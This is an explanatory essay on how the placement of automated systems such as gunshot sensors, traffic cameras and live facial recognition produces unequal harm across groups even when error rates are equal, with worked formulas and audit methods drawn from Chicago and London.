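# Unequal harm from where AI is deployed: measuring who is exposed as well as how the system behaves

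## How a system with equal error rates can harm groups unequally

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether automated systems treat groups of people differently without good reason. Most of its tests look at a system's results. An auditor sorts the cases a system has processed by race, sex, age or language, and checks whether the system made errors more often for one group than for another. Such a gap is output bias, a difference between groups in how the system treats the people it acts on. The textbook chapter *Testing discrimination in practice* gives the example of langid.py, a widely used program that identifies the language of a text. In a 2016 study, the program failed to recognise 13.2% of tweets in African-American English as English, compared with 7.6% of tweets in the English more typical of white Americans.

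The same chapter warns against treating a passed test as proof that a system is fair. A system can pass and still harm groups unequally because of where people choose to use it. If an organisation runs a system that is equally accurate for two groups far more often on one of them, that group will face more of its mistakes.

Placement is the decision about which areas, programmes, languages or accounts a system covers and which it leaves out. London's Metropolitan Police makes a placement decision whenever it picks a street for its face-scanning cameras. An exposure is one occasion on which the system acts on a person, such as a scan of a face, a score for a benefit claim or a check on a post. The exposure rate is the number of exposures per person in a group over a stated period. Placement and the way people live both strongly affect that rate. A cleaner who walks past the camera twice a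 day is exposed more often than a neighbour who works from home.

### The arithmetic

Two more quantities complete the picture. The error rate per exposure is the share of exposures that end in a wrong result. The harm rate per person is the number of harmful events per person in the whole group, whether or not the system ever acted on each of them. They fit together as follows:

harm rate per person = exposure rate × error rate per exposure × severity

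Severity is the average harm caused by one error. An auditor who only wants to count errors can set it to 1. The formula is true by arithmetic, since scans per person times errors per scan gives errors per person. It doesn't explain why one group is scanned more, but it helps prevent readers from mistaking the error rate for the harm per person.

In a hypothetical example, two groups have 100,000 residents each, and a face-scanning system raises a false alert once in every 50,000 scans for both groups. The police scan people in group A an average of 12 times a year and people in group B an average of 3 times.

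| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Scans per person per year | 12 | 3 |
| Scans per year | 1,200,000 | 300,000 |
| False alerts per scan | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| False alerts per year | 24 | 6 |
| False alerts per year if the error rate halves | 12 | 3 |

Group A suffers four times as many false alerts as group B, although the system would pass any test of equal error rates. Such a test divides mistakes by scans, so someone who walks past the camera 12 times is counted 12 times, and someone who never walks past it is not counted. Dividing by residents instead shows the disparity, with 24 false alerts per 100,000 residents in group A and 6 per 100,000 in group B. The result can change a good deal depending on whether the comparison population is residents, passers-by or claimants.

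Halving the error rate cuts the alerts to 12 and 3, which spares 15 people a year an unpleasant encounter and narrows the gap from 18 alerts to 9, so it is well worth doing. But group A still gets four times as many alerts as group B, because the lower error rate applies equally to both. To equalise the harm through accuracy alone, the vendor would have to bring the error rate in group A down to 1 in 200,000 and leave group B at 1 in 50,000, and the system would then fail the test of equal error rates that it now passes.

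In practice, groups often differ in both exposure and error rates. If the system also erred twice as often on faces from group A, the ratio would be 8, and an analyst could work out how much of the disparity comes from exposure and how much from errors. The identity uses averages and counts events, so it does not show how the harm is distributed within a group. Twenty-four false alerts may mean that officers stopped 24 people once each, or that they repeatedly stopped a handful of people who resemble someone on the watchlist. A ratio of 4 also does not show whether the police had a good enough reason to scan group A more often.

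### Three forms of unequal placement

The worked example shows the simplest form of this harm, in which a burdensome system is used more heavily on one group than on another. A system is burdensome when its use imposes something on the people it covers, such as a stop, an investigation or a demand for documents. Eubanks (2018), in *The Digital Poorhouse*, a magazine extract from a book on automated public services in the United States, writes that poor and marginalised people face more data collection than others when they claim public benefits, walk through heavily policed neighbourhoods, enter the health care system or cross a national border.

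When a system benefits the people it covers, leaving people out can also harm them. *Testing discrimination in practice* points out that a manipulative online advertisement harms the people who see it, whereas an advertisement for a job or a flat may harm the people who never see it. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2026), a law review article from about 2019, describes a case of the second kind. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a charge with the federal employment regulator, contending that a Facebook tool let employers show advertisements for work such as roofing and driving to men only. The organisation's lawyer explained why plaintiffs were hard to find: "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing."

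The harm identity gives the wrong answer when applied mechanically to a protective system. People outside the system have an exposure rate of zero, so the formula puts their harm at zero even though they are the ones who lost out. The remedy is to redefine the harmful event. Suppose a bank runs software that blocks eight in ten scam payments, but only on payments made through its app. Group A uses the app, group B pays by telephone, and criminals attempt 1,000 scams a year against each. If the harmful event is a scam that gets through, for any customer, the count is 200 for group A and 1,000 for group B. An audit of the software's error rates would miss this difference because its sample would contain no payments from group B.

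In the remaining form, an organisation uses the same system on everyone but has weaker safeguards for some groups. In the two-group example, an officer might review each alert before anyone acts on it. Group B's officers have time and throw out three in four false alerts, while group A's are busy and throw out one in four. This leaves group A with 18 wrongful stops and group B with an average of 1.5. The ratio rises from 4 to 12, even though the software still has the same error rates per scan for both groups. An auditor will miss this by testing only the software, but will find it by testing the whole process, including the officers' reviews.

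Safeguards also affect how much harm a mistake does. Katyal notes that an algorithm's error can be ruinous, particularly for less wealthy people, because it may lead to the loss of a job, housing, credit or insurance. A case in *Weapons of Math Destruction* (O'Neil, 2016) shows how much the harm depends on what a person has to fall back on. Sarah Wysocki taught fifth grade in Washington, D.C., where a statistical estimate of her effect on pupils' test scores made up half of her evaluation. In 2011 the district dismissed her and 205 others for low scores, although her principal had given her excellent reviews. She suspected that teachers at her pupils' earlier school had inflated their marks, which would have made her results look worse. The district called the evidence suggestive but not conclusive and let the dismissal stand. She was out of work for only a few days, because her principal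 and others vouched for her and a school in a wealthy suburb hired her. The same score would have done far more harm to a teacher without such references.

### Where the idea comes from

Several lines of work came close to describing this kind of harm before anyone tried to measure it. In 1996 Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted bias in computer systems into three categories. In the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's summary, preexisting bias is rooted in social institutions and practices, technical bias arises from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. Emergent bias includes cases where a system becomes unfair after its designers have finished with it, but the category doesn't account for how often the system is used, or on whom.

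Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, identified six sources of harm, from the state of the world that the data record to the way people use the finished model. They called the last of these deployment bias, meaning a mismatch between the problem a model was built to solve and the way people use it. Their example is a tool that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, which courts then use to help set the length of a sentence. The term can be confused with unequal placement, which is a separate problem. A face scanner that does exactly the job its makers intended has no deployment bias in this sense, even if it is used four times as often in one district as in another.

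Suresh and Guttag's framework comes closer to addressing placement under another heading, measurement bias, which covers faults in how people record data. If a factory watches one group of workers more closely, it will observe more errors in that group, and the apparently higher error rate may then lead the factory to watch them even more closely. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's placement creates the records later used to decide its placement. Suresh and Guttag are concerned with how the extra monitoring affects the data and, through the data, the model. Their categories don't cover the burden of the monitoring itself, which the workers would feel even if nobody trained a model on the records.

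Writers on poverty asked who is subject to automated systems in the first place. O'Neil, a mathematician, wrote that the privileged "are processed more by people, the masses by machines". She argues that scoring systems are cheap and designed to handle many people, so a fast-food chain or a city school district short of money will use them, while an exclusive law firm or private school relies on recommendations and interviews. She gives examples but no rates for how often this happens.

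Eubanks's 2018 book *Automating Inequality*, the source of the magazine extract, builds its argument on three cases. New America's *Dismantling the Digital Poorhouse* lists them as an automated eligibility system for public assistance in Indiana, a system for allocating housing to homeless people in Los Angeles and a model for predicting child abuse in Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania case best shows the effect of where a system is deployed. The model depends on records from public services, and a review in Inside Higher Ed points out that the state gathers no such records on wealthier families whose troubles might lead them to neglect a child. An employee of the company building the system told Eubanks that data from babysitters, therapists and rehabilitation centres would be useful, but that nobody would agree to let the government collect them. So the model can describe only families who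 depend on public services, however accurate its scores are. Case studies like these can show how a burden comes to fall where it does, but they do not give exposure rates for poor and rich families to compare.

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) give the clearest early statement that equal error rates can coexist with unequal harm in *POTs*, short for "protective optimization technologies", their name for tools that let people push back against a system from outside. They imagine a predictive policing program whose designers define fairness as equal false positives in patrol dispatches across regions. They argue that the program could meet that standard while the police still sent too many patrols to minority areas. They add that an even-handed distribution of officers can still hurt minorities more if contact with the police is more dangerous for them.

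Kulynych and colleagues trace the mistake to the designers' estimate of social benefit. A provider chooses a system's settings, θ*, by weighing its own gain against its estimate of the benefit to society. Let θ° be the settings it would have chosen had it known the true social benefit, B. The difference, ΔB = B(θ*) − B(θ°), is negative when the estimate leaves out something that matters to people. In the policing example, the estimate includes false positives but omits the number of dispatches. For one class of benefit functions, Kulynych and colleagues show that the loss grows roughly with the square of the error in the estimate, so doubling the error roughly quadruples the loss. The police program is hypothetical, and the argument shows only that such a case is possible.

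### Harm without any error

Kulynych and colleagues also mention a face recognition system that is completely fair with respect to skin colour and still costs the whole population some of its privacy. Here nothing has gone wrong with any scan. A correct scan takes something from the person too, as does a correct fraud check that holds up a payment for three weeks or a justified request for documents that costs a morning's wages. The identity needs another term to allow for this:

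burden per person = exposure rate × (cost of one exposure + error rate per exposure × severity)

Suppose a false alert does as much harm as 10,000 ordinary scans. If one scan in 50,000 produces a false alert, errors add only a fifth to the average harm per scan. If an ordinary scan counts as one unit of harm, group A bears 14.4 units per person a year and group B 3.6. A system with no errors would reduce these only to 12 and 3. This comparison depends on how much harm a single scan does, and people disagree about that. Someone who thinks an unnoticed scan does a passer-by no harm will count only errors, while someone who minds being watched will find that errors are the smaller part of the problem.

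ProPublica journalists found that Chicago's traffic cameras ticketed households in majority Black and Latino ZIP codes at twice the rate of those in white areas, as Ionescu (2022) reports in *Chicago Traffic Cameras Issue Most Tickets to Black and Latino Drivers*. Yet according to Criminal Legal News' *Chicago's Traffic Camera Program*, the city had spread the cameras roughly evenly among Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, so counting cameras would not have revealed the disparity. In 2020, when Black and Latino workers were more likely to keep travelling to work while many white workers stayed at home, the rate in Black neighbourhoods rose to three times the white rate.

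Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, used mobile phone location data to estimate the racial make-up of drivers on particular Chicago streets. They found that camera tickets matched it better than police stops did. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* reports that the cameras still ticketed Black drivers slightly more than their share of the traffic would predict, and the researchers had to infer a ticketed driver's race from the census tract to which the ticket went. Together, the two studies suggest that ticketing is close to even per passing car but far from even per household. They do not establish why, since road design may also lead people to drive faster in some areas.

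This pattern can arise even if the cameras read every number plate correctly, and a fine is a burden on a household with little money whether or not the driver was speeding. The cameras also prevent some injuries. Criminal Legal News cites research from the University of Illinois Chicago that credits speed cameras with a 15% reduction in fatal and severe-injury crashes. An estimate of the harm from one exposure would have to weigh this benefit against the fines, and the people who pay the fines are not always the people who would otherwise have been hit.

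## Recording where a system operates and whom it reaches

An audit of placement begins with an inventory of everywhere an organisation runs a system and everywhere it could run it but doesn't. A count of devices is not enough, as Chicago's traffic cameras show. A useful entry records what the system covers, when coverage began and ended, who made the decision and why, and how an auditor can count the exposures. The inventory should come before any test for errors, because people the system never covers can't appear in a sample of its results.

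### Choices made before a system runs

A system's reach depends mostly on a few organisational choices that have little to do with the model. The table gives an invented but typical example of each.

| Choice | Example | One exposure | Who usually holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Police fit microphones in some districts | Officers sent to a street after an alert | Police, emergency call centre, vendor |
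| Programme | An agency scores claims for housing benefit but not for business grants | One claim scored | The agency |
| Language | A platform runs its abuse filter on English posts only | One post checked | The platform |
| Account type | A bank screens payments for personal customers only | One payment checked | The bank |
| Hours of use | Police switch on face-scanning cameras on Saturday nights | One face scanned | Police deployment log |
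| Exemptions | An agency skips claims below a set amount | None, so the auditor counts skipped cases | Whoever maintains the rule |

Operating hours are easy to overlook because a map of locations doesn't show them. If police run face-scanning cameras for 60 hours a week in one district and 5 in another, the map marks both as covered. The hours also affect who is scanned, since a camera running on weekday mornings mostly scans people on their way to work.

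Exemptions tend to leave the fewest records, because software normally logs each case it checks but often logs nothing when a rule tells it to skip one. To find out who benefits from an exemption, an auditor needs the rule itself and a count of cases from another source, such as an agency's full register of claims.

### How a gunshot alert brings police to a street

Records from a single gunshot detection system can end up with several organizations. ShotSpotter, made by the Californian company SoundThinking, is a network of microphones that listen for gunfire. *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021), a report by the city's Office of Inspector General, describes how an alert reaches officers. Software flags a noise that resembles a gunshot and estimates its location from the times and angles at which the sound reached several sensors. A company employee listens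 to the recording and decides whether it was gunfire. If the employee decides it was, an alert appears in an app, and a police analyst reports it to the city's emergency communications office. That office gives the event a number and sends officers with the same priority as a gun crime in progress.

SoundThinking holds the sensor locations and the audio. The emergency office holds the time, place and outcome of each alert, and the police department holds the reports on anyone its officers stopped.

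What counts as one exposure depends on the harm. Someone who objects to microphones in the street might count each day a resident spends within their range. For the burden of policing, the better unit is one dispatch of officers to a street, which may lead to a stop. Microphones can increase dispatches substantially. A 2020 study of St. Louis, which the Inspector General cites, found that after the city installed the sensors, 911 calls about shots fell by roughly 30%, while police responses to reported gunfire rose by 80%.

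### Where the microphones are

For years the public had no full map of the sensors. Jannene (2024) reports in *See Where Milwaukee's Secret ShotSpotter Sensors Are* that the city's police and SoundThinking both declined requests for the locations there. In February 2024, WIRED published an analysis of a leaked document listing the locations of 25,580 sensors. Its reporters, Dhruv Mehrotra and Joey Scott, treated a neighbourhood as covered if it contained at least one sensor. They then used the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau's ongoing household survey, to see who lived there.

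People of Color in Tech (2024) reports WIRED's finding that more than 12 million people live near a sensor. Nearly 70% of residents in the covered neighbourhoods were Black or Latino. Nearly three-quarters of those neighbourhoods had a nonwhite majority, and the average household earned a little over $50,000 a year.

The 70% figure pools the whole country, so it doesn't show how unevenly each city places its sensors. The cities that buy gunshot detection may have larger Black and Latino populations than the country as a whole, which would raise the figure even if placement within each city were even. Only a comparison within each city isolates uneven placement. People of Color in Tech reports that in Winston-Salem, North Carolina, and Fort Myers, Florida, the Black share of residents in sensor areas differed sharply from the share citywide. In Milwaukee, the leaked map showed two clusters,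 one on the overwhelmingly Black near north side and one on the overwhelmingly Hispanic near south side. Jannene found no sensors in majority-white neighbourhoods.

WIRED's rule for coverage is also imprecise in some cases. The system needs several microphones to locate a shot, so it can cover a neighbourhood that has no microphones but lies between others that have them.

Defenders of the system reply that sensors are placed where shootings happen, and in Milwaukee they largely are. Jannene compared the leaked map with a police crime map and found that the sensors covered the areas with the most homicides and non-fatal shootings but left out parts of the northwest side where shooting rates were also substantial. WTTW News' *New Survey Finds Support for Gunshot Detection System* (2026) reports that Chicago used the system only on the South and West sides, where the vast majority of the city's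 violent crime occurs and most residents are Black or Latino.

An auditor who wants to test that reply has to know how much shooting happens in the areas without sensors, and police counts of gunfire are a poor guide to it. Research in Washington, D.C., cited by the Inspector General, found that residents called 911 about only 12.4% of gunfire incidents, so police records will tend to show more gunfire wherever there are sensors. Homicides and gunshot injuries are a safer measure, because police learn of most of them with or without sensors.

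The inventory should also record who decided where the system operates. Milwaukee's police told Jannene that they pick the area and SoundThinking picks the exact spots. So the police would have to explain why the northwest side has partial coverage, and the company would have to explain why it put a microphone on one roof and not the next.

### What Chicago's logs record

Chicago was ShotSpotter's largest customer. The city's police had sensors in parts of four districts in 2012, and a 2018 contract extended coverage to 12 districts and 100 square miles, just over two-fifths of the city. The Inspector General counted 50,176 alerts that led to a dispatch between January 2020 and May 2021, or about 97 a day. Nearly a quarter came from two districts, South Chicago and Calumet.

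The number of alerts officers answered each month rose from 1,270 in February 2020 to 4,000 in May 2021, although the contract covered 12 districts throughout. A coverage map would have looked much the same in both months. The main weakness of the leaked map as evidence of burden is that a sensor's presence in a neighbourhood does not show how often police went there.

Officers recorded evidence of a gun-related crime after 4,556 alerts, which is 9.1% of all dispatches and 10.9% of the 41,830 for which the emergency office had an outcome on file. The Inspector General could link 1,056 alerts to at least one stop. Officers stopped 1,740 people in those cases and recovered a gun after 152 of the alerts.

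SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* objects that the Inspector General worked from incomplete data and examined how police used the tool, not how well it worked. The objection is fair about accuracy. A shooter may leave before officers arrive, and officers may not find the casings, so the 9.1% is not the share of alerts that were real gunshots. The dispute matters less for an audit of where the system is placed, because officers went out on tens of thousands of calls whether or not anyone had fired.

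The count of stops is probably too low. The Inspector General found another 1,366 stop reports that mentioned ShotSpotter but matched no alert, and staff read a sample of 72. Many of those cited how often alerts came from the area rather than a particular alert. The Inspector General concluded that the system had changed how some officers perceive and treat people in places with frequent alerts. An auditor who counted only the stops that followed a specific alert would miss this burden, which also comes from where the system is deployed.

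Chicago has been without ShotSpotter since 23 September 2024, when the company stopped sending regular alerts, according to South Side Weekly. Mayor Brandon Johnson had declined to renew the contract. *Study: ShotSpotter may have saved 49 lives a year in Chicago* (Hecke, 2026) reports that pressure to replace the system has grown since, and that a working paper estimated it may have prevented about 49 deaths a year, a finding its researchers call inconclusive.

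In October 2026 Chicago's chief procurement officer, Sharla Roberts, told the council that a gunshot detection pilot would start in six districts. WTTW News' *Chicago to Test New Gunshot Detection System in 6 South, West Side Districts* (2026) lists them. Council members objected, and in November Roberts halted the pilot and said a new version would test several firms' products. Nearly 72% of voters had just backed a return to gunshot detection in a non-binding referendum. On 18 November the council gave Roberts 30 days to award a contract or explain the delay, as Lum (2026) reports in *Chicago City Council sets 30-day deadline for ShotSpotter replacement*.

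The plans differ in placement as well as timing. Hecke (2026) reports in *Chicago voters to weigh in on restoring gunshot-detection technology* that the city had asked nine companies to propose a citywide network, whereas all six pilot districts had ShotSpotter before. An auditor could record both options in an inventory before anyone installs a microphone.

### Estimating placement from the street

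Outsiders can sometimes measure placement without the operator's help. Sheng, Yao and Goel (2021), in *Surveilling Surveillance*, used Google Street View images to estimate the number of surveillance cameras in 16 large cities, ten of them American. In each city they picked 100,000 random points on the road network and used one roadside image from each point, 1.6 million in all.

A camera fills perhaps 30 to 50 of the more than 400,000 pixels in such an image, so nobody could search all the images by eye. The researchers trained an image model on photographs from San Francisco, where the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had obtained the locations of cameras that prosecutors could use. In tests the model found 63% of the cameras, and 58% of the objects it marked were cameras. It flagged about 6,000 of the 1.6 million images, and three people independently checked each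 one.

The researchers then scaled up from the cameras they had confirmed:

cameras in the city = confirmed cameras ÷ (share of roadside photographed × share of cameras the model finds)

The Chicago images covered about 14% of the roadside and showed 382 confirmed cameras. Dividing 382 by 0.14 × 0.63 gives roughly 4,300 cameras, or 0.41 per kilometre of road. Boston and New York had about 0.6 per kilometre, and Los Angeles had 0.16.

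For the American cities, Sheng and colleagues matched each image to its census block group, a small area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. They defined minority residents as those who were Hispanic or did not identify as white. Cameras appeared in 0.38% of images from block groups where half the residents were minority, compared with 0.2% where a tenth were. Some of that gap reflects land use, because shops and warehouses have more cameras than houses do. After adjustment for city and zoning, the gap calculated from their published coefficients is about 0.13 percentage points, down from 0.18. The rate rose until the minority share reached about 60%, then levelled off. The researchers do not know why the pattern exists.

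The totals are probably too low. The estimate for New York was 10,100 cameras, while the city's police reportedly have access to 18,000, some of them presumably indoors or out of sight of the road. The 63% figure comes from San Francisco alone. An error there would shift the totals for other cities, but would distort the comparison between neighbourhoods only if the model detected cameras more easily on some kinds of street than on others. Because of a coding mistake, the researchers used the oldest available photograph from 2015 to 2021 at each point in the American cities instead of the newest, so they withdrew their analysis of change over time.

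The bigger limit for an audit of an AI system is that a photograph can't show who owns a camera, whether it works or whether anyone runs face recognition on the footage. Sheng and colleagues measured only where a system could watch people. Some of the cameras they found belong to shopkeepers who installed them to protect their own premises.

### What each source of placement data leaves out

Official logs are the best source for counting exposures because they have a line for each event, but they contain only the events on which the system acted. Type Investigations (2024) and the South Side Weekly compared alerts from Chicago's gunshot sensors with public crime data and found no alert for more than 20% of the shootings and reckless firearm discharges inside the covered area between January 2023 and August 2024. The missed events included at least 180 gun homicides. The contract required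 the sensors to detect 90% of outdoor, unsuppressed gunfire above .25 calibre, so some of the missed shootings may have fallen outside its terms. Either way, the alert log omits anyone whose shooting did not set off an alert, and an auditor who treats the system as protective needs to find those people in other records.

Freedom-of-information requests can uncover the reasons for a placement, which logs rarely contain. South Side Weekly used one to obtain the meeting notes of a group that advised Chicago on alternatives to ShotSpotter. However, agencies can refuse requests, and they can't release records they don't have. FOX 2 Detroit's *'ShotSpotter' sensor locations leaked, critics allege discrimination* reports that Detroit's police had no access to the city's sensor locations. Practice seems to vary, since Riverfront Times quotes a St. Louis County police spokesperson as saying the force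 knew where its sensors were. A city can avoid the problem with a contract that requires the vendor to hand over the locations and keep them current.

Leaks can reveal what both the vendor and the police want to keep private. But a leaked list describes one moment, and outsiders can't easily check whether it is complete or ask for an update. Leaks can also expose consequences that a map of sensors can't. EPIC's *WIRED: Here Are the Secret Locations of ShotSpotter Gunfire Sensors* (2024) cites an internal report from the prosecutor's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago. The report found that nearly a third of arrests following an alert had nothing to do with a gun. EPIC, a privacy group that has petitioned the Justice Department over where cities put the sensors, argues that alerts send officers into minority neighbourhoods expecting gunfire, and that residents then face arrest on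 old warrants or for minor offences.

Outside sampling needs nobody's permission and uses the same method everywhere, so it is good for comparing cities. It works only for systems that are visible from outside. Photographs can't show a model that scores benefit claims, and even a rooftop microphone would be hard to spot from a passing car.

Most audits will need to combine sources. For gunshot detection, sensor locations show who lives in the monitored area, dispatch records show how often police came, and stop reports show what happened to the people they stopped. Joining those records can depend on clerical habits. In about 80% of the cases that the Chicago Inspector General matched, officers had written only the last five digits of the ten-digit event number, so staff had to reconstruct the rest before they could link a stop to an alert.

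## Comparing exposure across groups

Once an inventory shows where a system runs, an auditor can work out how its exposures divide between groups. This requires choosing a denominator, and the same scans can show a large disparity or none depending on that choice.

### The exposure ratio and its comparison population

The exposure ratio is one group's exposure rate divided by another's, which was 4 for groups A and B in the earlier example. Often an auditor knows only what share of the scans fell on a group, and the ratio then follows from two shares:

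exposure ratio = [s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ [c ÷ (1 − c)]

Here s is the group's share of the scans and c is its share of the comparison population. The result compares the group with everyone outside it.

Suppose police scan 10,000 faces on a high street and 3,000 of them belong to Black people, so s is 30%. The table compares those scans with four populations. The 13.5% is London's real figure, and the other shares are invented.

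| Comparison population | Black share | Exposure ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Residents of the whole city | 13.5% | 2.7 |
| Residents of all the city's high-crime areas | 20% | 1.7 |
| People who walk past the cameras | 30% | 1.0 |
| Residents of the ward around the high street | 40% | 0.6 |

City residents are the natural comparison group for measuring the burden of camera placement, because they include the people the police chose not to scan. Residents of the ward, a small district that elects local councillors, are a poor comparison group. Comparing against them shows which neighbours use the high street, but misses the effect of the decision to put cameras there.

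Using passers-by as the comparison population hides the effect of where police put the camera. The camera tries to scan everyone who walks past, so the exposure ratio between groups comes out close to 1 at any location, even if a force parks its van outside the same market every day for a year. Passers-by are the right population only for testing the software's error rate per exposure.

Comparing high-crime areas lets an auditor check whether places with the same need for a system received the same coverage. The result depends on how the auditor measures crime, and police records partly reflect where police have been. For a protective system, the main denominator is usually the people who need it. For gunshot sensors, that would be everyone who was shot, whether or not a sensor covered the street.

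Face recognition adds one more population, the people the police are looking for. Suppose 25% of them are Black but 40% of correct matches are of Black people. The formula gives a ratio of 2, so a wanted Black person is twice as likely to be found as another wanted person. Camera locations or software that recognises Black faces more reliably could cause this difference. The comparison takes the list of wanted people as given, so it cannot detect bias in how officers drew up the list.

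### Concentration and repeat exposure

A concentration curve compares exposure across the full range of areas, whereas a ratio compares only two groups. The auditor ranks areas from the lowest share of Black residents to the highest, then plots the running total of scans against the running total of residents. If police scan residents at the same rate in every area, the curve follows the diagonal.

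Suppose five districts of equal population, ranked from lowest to highest Black share, have 10%, 10%, 15%, 25% and 40% of the scans. The first three districts hold 60% of the residents but only 35% of the scans, so the concentration curve falls below the diagonal. The concentration index is twice the area between the curve and the diagonal, which is 0.30 here. An index close to 1 means that nearly all the scans fall in the few areas with the highest Black share. An index of 0 usually means an even spread, but a curve that crosses the diagonal can also produce it, so the curve is still worth drawing.

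The curve needs counts of scans, which can differ greatly from counts of deployments. Greater Manchester Police's *Live Facial Recognition Register of Deployments* (2026) lists seven deployments between 21 November and 29 December 2025, which scanned 134,771 faces in total. Two of them, at Bolton Interchange and Pendleton Precinct, together scanned 5,028 faces, so they make up 29% of the deployments but less than 4% of the faces.

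Even a count of faces does not show how many people the police scanned. Three million scans could be three million people scanned once or 300,000 people scanned ten times each. The exposure rate hides the difference, because it is a product:

exposure rate = share of the group scanned at least once × average scans per person scanned

Police logs can't supply either term. London's Metropolitan Police immediately deletes a passer-by's biometric data if the person isn't wanted. This protects privacy but removes the only record that could show the same person passing twice. An auditor would have to ask residents how often they pass the cameras, or use mobile phone location data, as Xu and colleagues did for Chicago's drivers.

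### Watchlists, alerts and false alerts

Zoë Garbett, a Green Party member of the London Assembly who campaigns against live facial recognition (LFR), has tracked the Metropolitan Police's use of it since its first operational deployment in 2020. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026) explains how it works. Officers load a watchlist of photographs of people they want to find. The software turns each passing face into a set of numbers describing its features and scores its similarity to every photograph on the list. If a score exceeds a threshold the police chose, the system alerts an officer, who compares the two images and decides whether to approach the person. An alert is false if the passer-by isn't the person in the photograph.

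The Metropolitan Police's rules allow a facial recognition watchlist to include people wanted by the courts and people living freely under conditions, such as registered sex offenders. A correct alert may therefore lead only to a check. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* reports that officers at the 2025 Notting Hill Carnival stopped 30 registered sex offenders and found three in breach of their conditions.

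Garbett counts 925 people whom officers stopped in 2025 and released without further action, compared with 1,130 arrests. The Met reports only about ten false alerts a year, so nearly all of the 925 were correct matches. An audit that counted only errors would miss almost all of these stops.

### Which parts of London the police chose

Garbett counts 23 uses of the technology by the Met in 2023, 180 in 2024 and 231 in 2025. The London Assembly's *Over half of all facial recognition deployments last year* (2025) reports that 92 of the 180 deployments in 2024 were in areas where the Black share of residents was above the London average. Its examples are Thornton Heath in Croydon (40.1%), Northumberland Park in Haringey (36%) and Deptford High Street in Lewisham (34%). Computer Weekly's *Met Police to deploy permanent facial recognition tech in Croydon* puts the London average at 13.5%, which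 matches the 2021 census. The magazine mistakenly gives the three local figures as shares of whole boroughs, which makes the boroughs look far more uniform than they are.

The headline figure of "over half" is 92 of 180 deployments, or 51%. Whether that is high depends on what share of London's wards have an above-average proportion of Black residents, which the release doesn't give. That share could be below half, because if Black residents are concentrated in a minority of wards, those wards raise the city's average and most others fall below it. If 40% of wards were above average, deployments scattered at random would put about 72 of the 180 in those wards, and 92 would be 28% more than expected. If 51% were above average, the headline would show no disparity.

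Census tables could give the share of wards that are above average, but wards are an imperfect baseline because police have little reason to scan faces on a quiet residential street. A better baseline would be the share of London's pedestrian traffic that passes through above-average areas. The deployment data are also imprecise, because Garbett's researchers had to approximate the locations from borough-level records, and the Met had not provided the better records she requested. Finally, a yes-or-no test treats an area at 14% the same as one at 40%, whereas a concentration curve would distinguish them.

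Westminster accounted for about 15% of the Met's facial recognition deployments in 2025 but nearly 30% of the faces scanned. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that the Met scanned more than one million faces there in 34 deployments, an average of about 29,000 per deployment. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* puts the Met's total for the year at more than 3.5 million faces. In Croydon, more than 30 van deployments from the start of 2024 to early 2025 scanned 128,518 faces, or about 4,000 each.

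Counting deployments therefore overstates Croydon's share of the scans and understates Westminster's. It also understates the growth in scanning, since deployments rose by 28% between 2024 and 2025 while scans roughly quadrupled from 891,748. Croydon's residents could still have the higher exposure rate per person, because many of Westminster's passers-by are tourists or occasional shoppers, while the same people are more likely to pass through a suburban town centre every week. Nobody has published the figures needed to compare the two rates.

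According to South West Londoner, the Met's annual report attributes demographic imbalances in alerts to deployments in crime hotspots, which often overlap with deprived communities. Garbett quotes the rule for these deployments, which defines a hotspot as an area 300 to 500 metres across where officers assess the crime rate, or how fast it is rising, to be in the top quarter for the local police command.

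Because the rule ranks each place against its own command area, a hotspot in a quiet part of London may have less crime than an ordinary street elsewhere. Every command area has a top quarter, so many places qualify and officers have to choose among them. A useful test would compare hotspots where the Met deployed with eligible ones where it did not, at similar crime levels. Crime does not seem to be the only influence on the choice. South West Londoner reports that Islington had no deployments in 2025 because its council had voted against the technology, while Garbett counts 31 in Newham after its council passed a similar motion.

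### Eight of ten false alerts

Between September 2024 and September 2025, the Met scanned 3,147,436 faces in 203 deployments of live facial recognition. The system raised 2,077 alerts, and 962 arrests followed (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). Ten of the alerts were false. Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*.

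The Met gives the false alert rate as 0.0003% of faces, or about 1 in 315,000, which is the risk to someone walking past. When an officer receives an alert, the chance that it has flagged the wrong person is about 1 in 208.

Officers did not stop four of the ten people and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes. A false alert can have much worse consequences. In February 2024 the system wrongly matched Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime activist, near London Bridge. South West Londoner reports that officers held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened him with arrest, although he showed them several identity documents.

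On the eight Black people, the BBC quotes the Met's report as saying that the sample is very small and that any imbalances are "not statistically significant". The quoted passage names neither the test nor the comparison population. A simple version is easy to run. If each false alert independently has probability p of falling on a Black person, the chance of eight or more in ten is

P = 45p⁸(1 − p)² + 10p⁹(1 − p) + p¹⁰

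If the software has the same error rate for everyone, p equals the Black share of the faces scanned. The table gives the result for four possible shares.

| Black share of faces scanned | Chance of 8 or more in 10 |
|---|---|
| 13.5% | about 4 in a million |
| 27% | about 7 in 10,000 |
| 40% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 5.5% |

The 13.5% row treats the people scanned as a cross-section of London, which they probably aren't. The 27% row is a rough ceiling based on the 2024 deployments. It assumes that all 92 deployments in above-average areas had the same Black share as Thornton Heath and that the other 88 matched the city average. The imbalance would arise by chance less than 5% of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance, unless about half the people scanned were Black, which the deployment records make unlikely.

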